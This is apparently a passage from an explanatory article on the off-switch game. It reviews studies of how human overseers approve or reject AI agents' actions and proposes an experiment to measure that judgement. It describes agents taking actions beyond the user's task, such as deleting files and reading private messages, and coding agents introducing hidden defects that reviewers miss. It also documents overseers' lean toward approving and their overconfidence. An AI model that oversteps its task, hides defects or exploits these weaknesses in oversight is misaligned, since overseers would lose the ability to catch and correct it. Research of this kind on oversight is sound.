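The robot that would otherwise act gains by asking through any of the interfaces, while the one that would otherwise shut down loses with the first three and roughly breaks even with the fourth. A logistic human would give both robots the same Δ, but the values differ here because these volunteers leaned towards approving.

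The study doesn't settle whether the logistic rule is wrong about this. Hossain and colleagues did not vary the stakes, so the harm in the harmful proposals may have been smaller than the benefit of the harmless ones, or harder to recognise. The groups were also small. After adjustment, the fourth interface let through 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful proposals than the third, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

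Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separately measures how well a person can tell harmful actions from harmless ones and how much evidence she wants before saying no. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends it for studies of AI-assisted decisions because two systems can produce the same accuracy with different patterns of error. On the method's standard scales, the volunteers' ability to tell the actions apart rises from 1.26 with the first interface to 1.77 with the fourth, and their lean towards approving falls from 0.75 to 0.19, where zero means no lean. The logistic rule's noise parameter does not capture this lean, and the rule has no other parameter for it.

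### Mistakes that look like preferences

A designer could add the missing parameter, b, by setting the log-odds of approval to (U + b)/β, where b is positive for someone inclined to say yes. But choices alone can't identify b, because a person who approves too readily makes the same choices as one who values every action more highly. To measure b, researchers need a separate standard for which actions are good.

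Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used the user's assigned task as the standard. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Among the 34 people who decided on every action separately, approval of the 7 varied widely:

| Action beyond the task | Approved | Log-odds |
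|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 2.0 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | −0.6 |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | −0.6 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | −0.6 |
| Read private messages | 35% | −0.6 |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | −0.7 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | −1.3 |

As a rough exercise, we can treat the 34 people as one person with a fixed β. The log-odds then have a mean of −0.36 and a variance of 1.0. The variance is more than twice the absolute value of the mean, so a robot that couldn't tell the seven actions apart would ask about them instead of dropping them.

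All of the gain comes from the phone call. If the user really wants the call, the robot is right to ask. If approving it is a mistake, all seven actions are bad and the robot should do none of them. Either reading is possible, since Yan separates what a task authorises from what a person prefers. Pooling people adds another ambiguity, because a 35% approval rate could mean that everyone is unsure or that about a third firmly want the action.

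Another group of 35 people set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% among the people who decided on every action. An "ask" rule therefore gives a robot that learns from rules only weak evidence that the person will judge its requests carefully.

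### One person, several noise levels

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers supervise a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect that caused no visible failure. The programmers found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one (39%). The rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. They fixed the defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between.

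These changes are hard to reconcile with a single β for each person. An estimate from one afternoon might be wrong by the next morning, or ten minutes later. But the numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

Asking people how sure they are wouldn't solve the problem. When the programmers missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time was a better guide. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. A robot could plausibly use the time someone spends on a decision as a sign of her current noise.

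In experiments with 12 people each, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Participants correctly judged 39% to 65% of a web-browsing agent's wrong results and 83% to 100% of its correct ones, depending on the display. A redesigned display made people more confident but not noticeably more accurate, and confidence rose most among those who had accepted a wrong result.

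### Whether accuracy rises with the stakes

People say they take more care when more is at stake. In a survey of 107 software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully than other requests, but 20.6% said they approved requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This fits the idea that people examine larger decisions more closely, but a plan is also easier to disagree with than a single command, and a rejection may be mistaken.

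Experiments that raised the stakes have had mixed results. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) asked 52 people to diagnose a made-up bone disease in virtual creatures, with AI advice that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group heard that the disease was mild and that their bonus was £1.50. The other heard that it was life-threatening and that their bonus was £4.50. The second group took longer, was no more accurate, and followed the wrong advice more often. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may hand a difficult judgement to the AI.

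*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about obscure visual details in films, some of them with access to AI advice that was usually wrong. Three of the experiments compared people who gained or lost $0.10 per answer with people who had nothing at stake. Among those with access to the advice, the stakes raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. People without the advice got about 28% right even with nothing at stake. Stakes therefore improved accuracy, but by less than removing the bad advice would have.

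Neither experiment tests the logistic rule directly. Both set the stakes for a whole group, whereas the rule describes how one person's accuracy changes from one decision to the next. Participants also received advice from an AI and were not deciding whether to stop one. An overseer would be in a similar position if the robot argued for its own proposal, but the off-switch game leaves out that possibility.

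The rule has better support as a description of simple choices. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalysed older experiments on how people use evidence and found that a logistic model fitted participants' choices significantly better than an earlier model with the same number of parameters. But paying participants had a negligible effect on their choices. If money had been their only incentive, the logistic rule would have predicted random choices from the unpaid group. People evidently care about being right for other reasons, so a researcher can't simply use the payment as U. In robotics, *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) describes the mismatch between the rule and human behaviour as a bottleneck, particularly when people and robots collaborate.

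No study appears to have fitted β to people's decisions about shutting down a robot or stopping an agent. The 2026 oversight experiments come closest, but they didn't systematically vary the size of the harm or benefit between decisions. A suitable experiment would give each proposal a known payoff, include gains and losses of the same sizes, and give the person enough information to tell them apart. The slope of the log-odds of approval against the payoff would then give 1/β, and any difference in error rates between gains and losses would show a lean toward approving or rejecting proposals.

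One hundred decisions, 50 at each of two stakes, would usually be enough to distinguish a logistic human from someone with a constant error rate. A logistic human with β = 2 errs 38% of the time at a stake of 1 and 12% at a stake of 4, and the standard error of that 26-point difference would be about 8 points. Estimating gains and losses separately would take 200 decisions. Anthropic's testers became much less careful after 50 prompts, so the experimenters would have to spread the decisions over several sessions.
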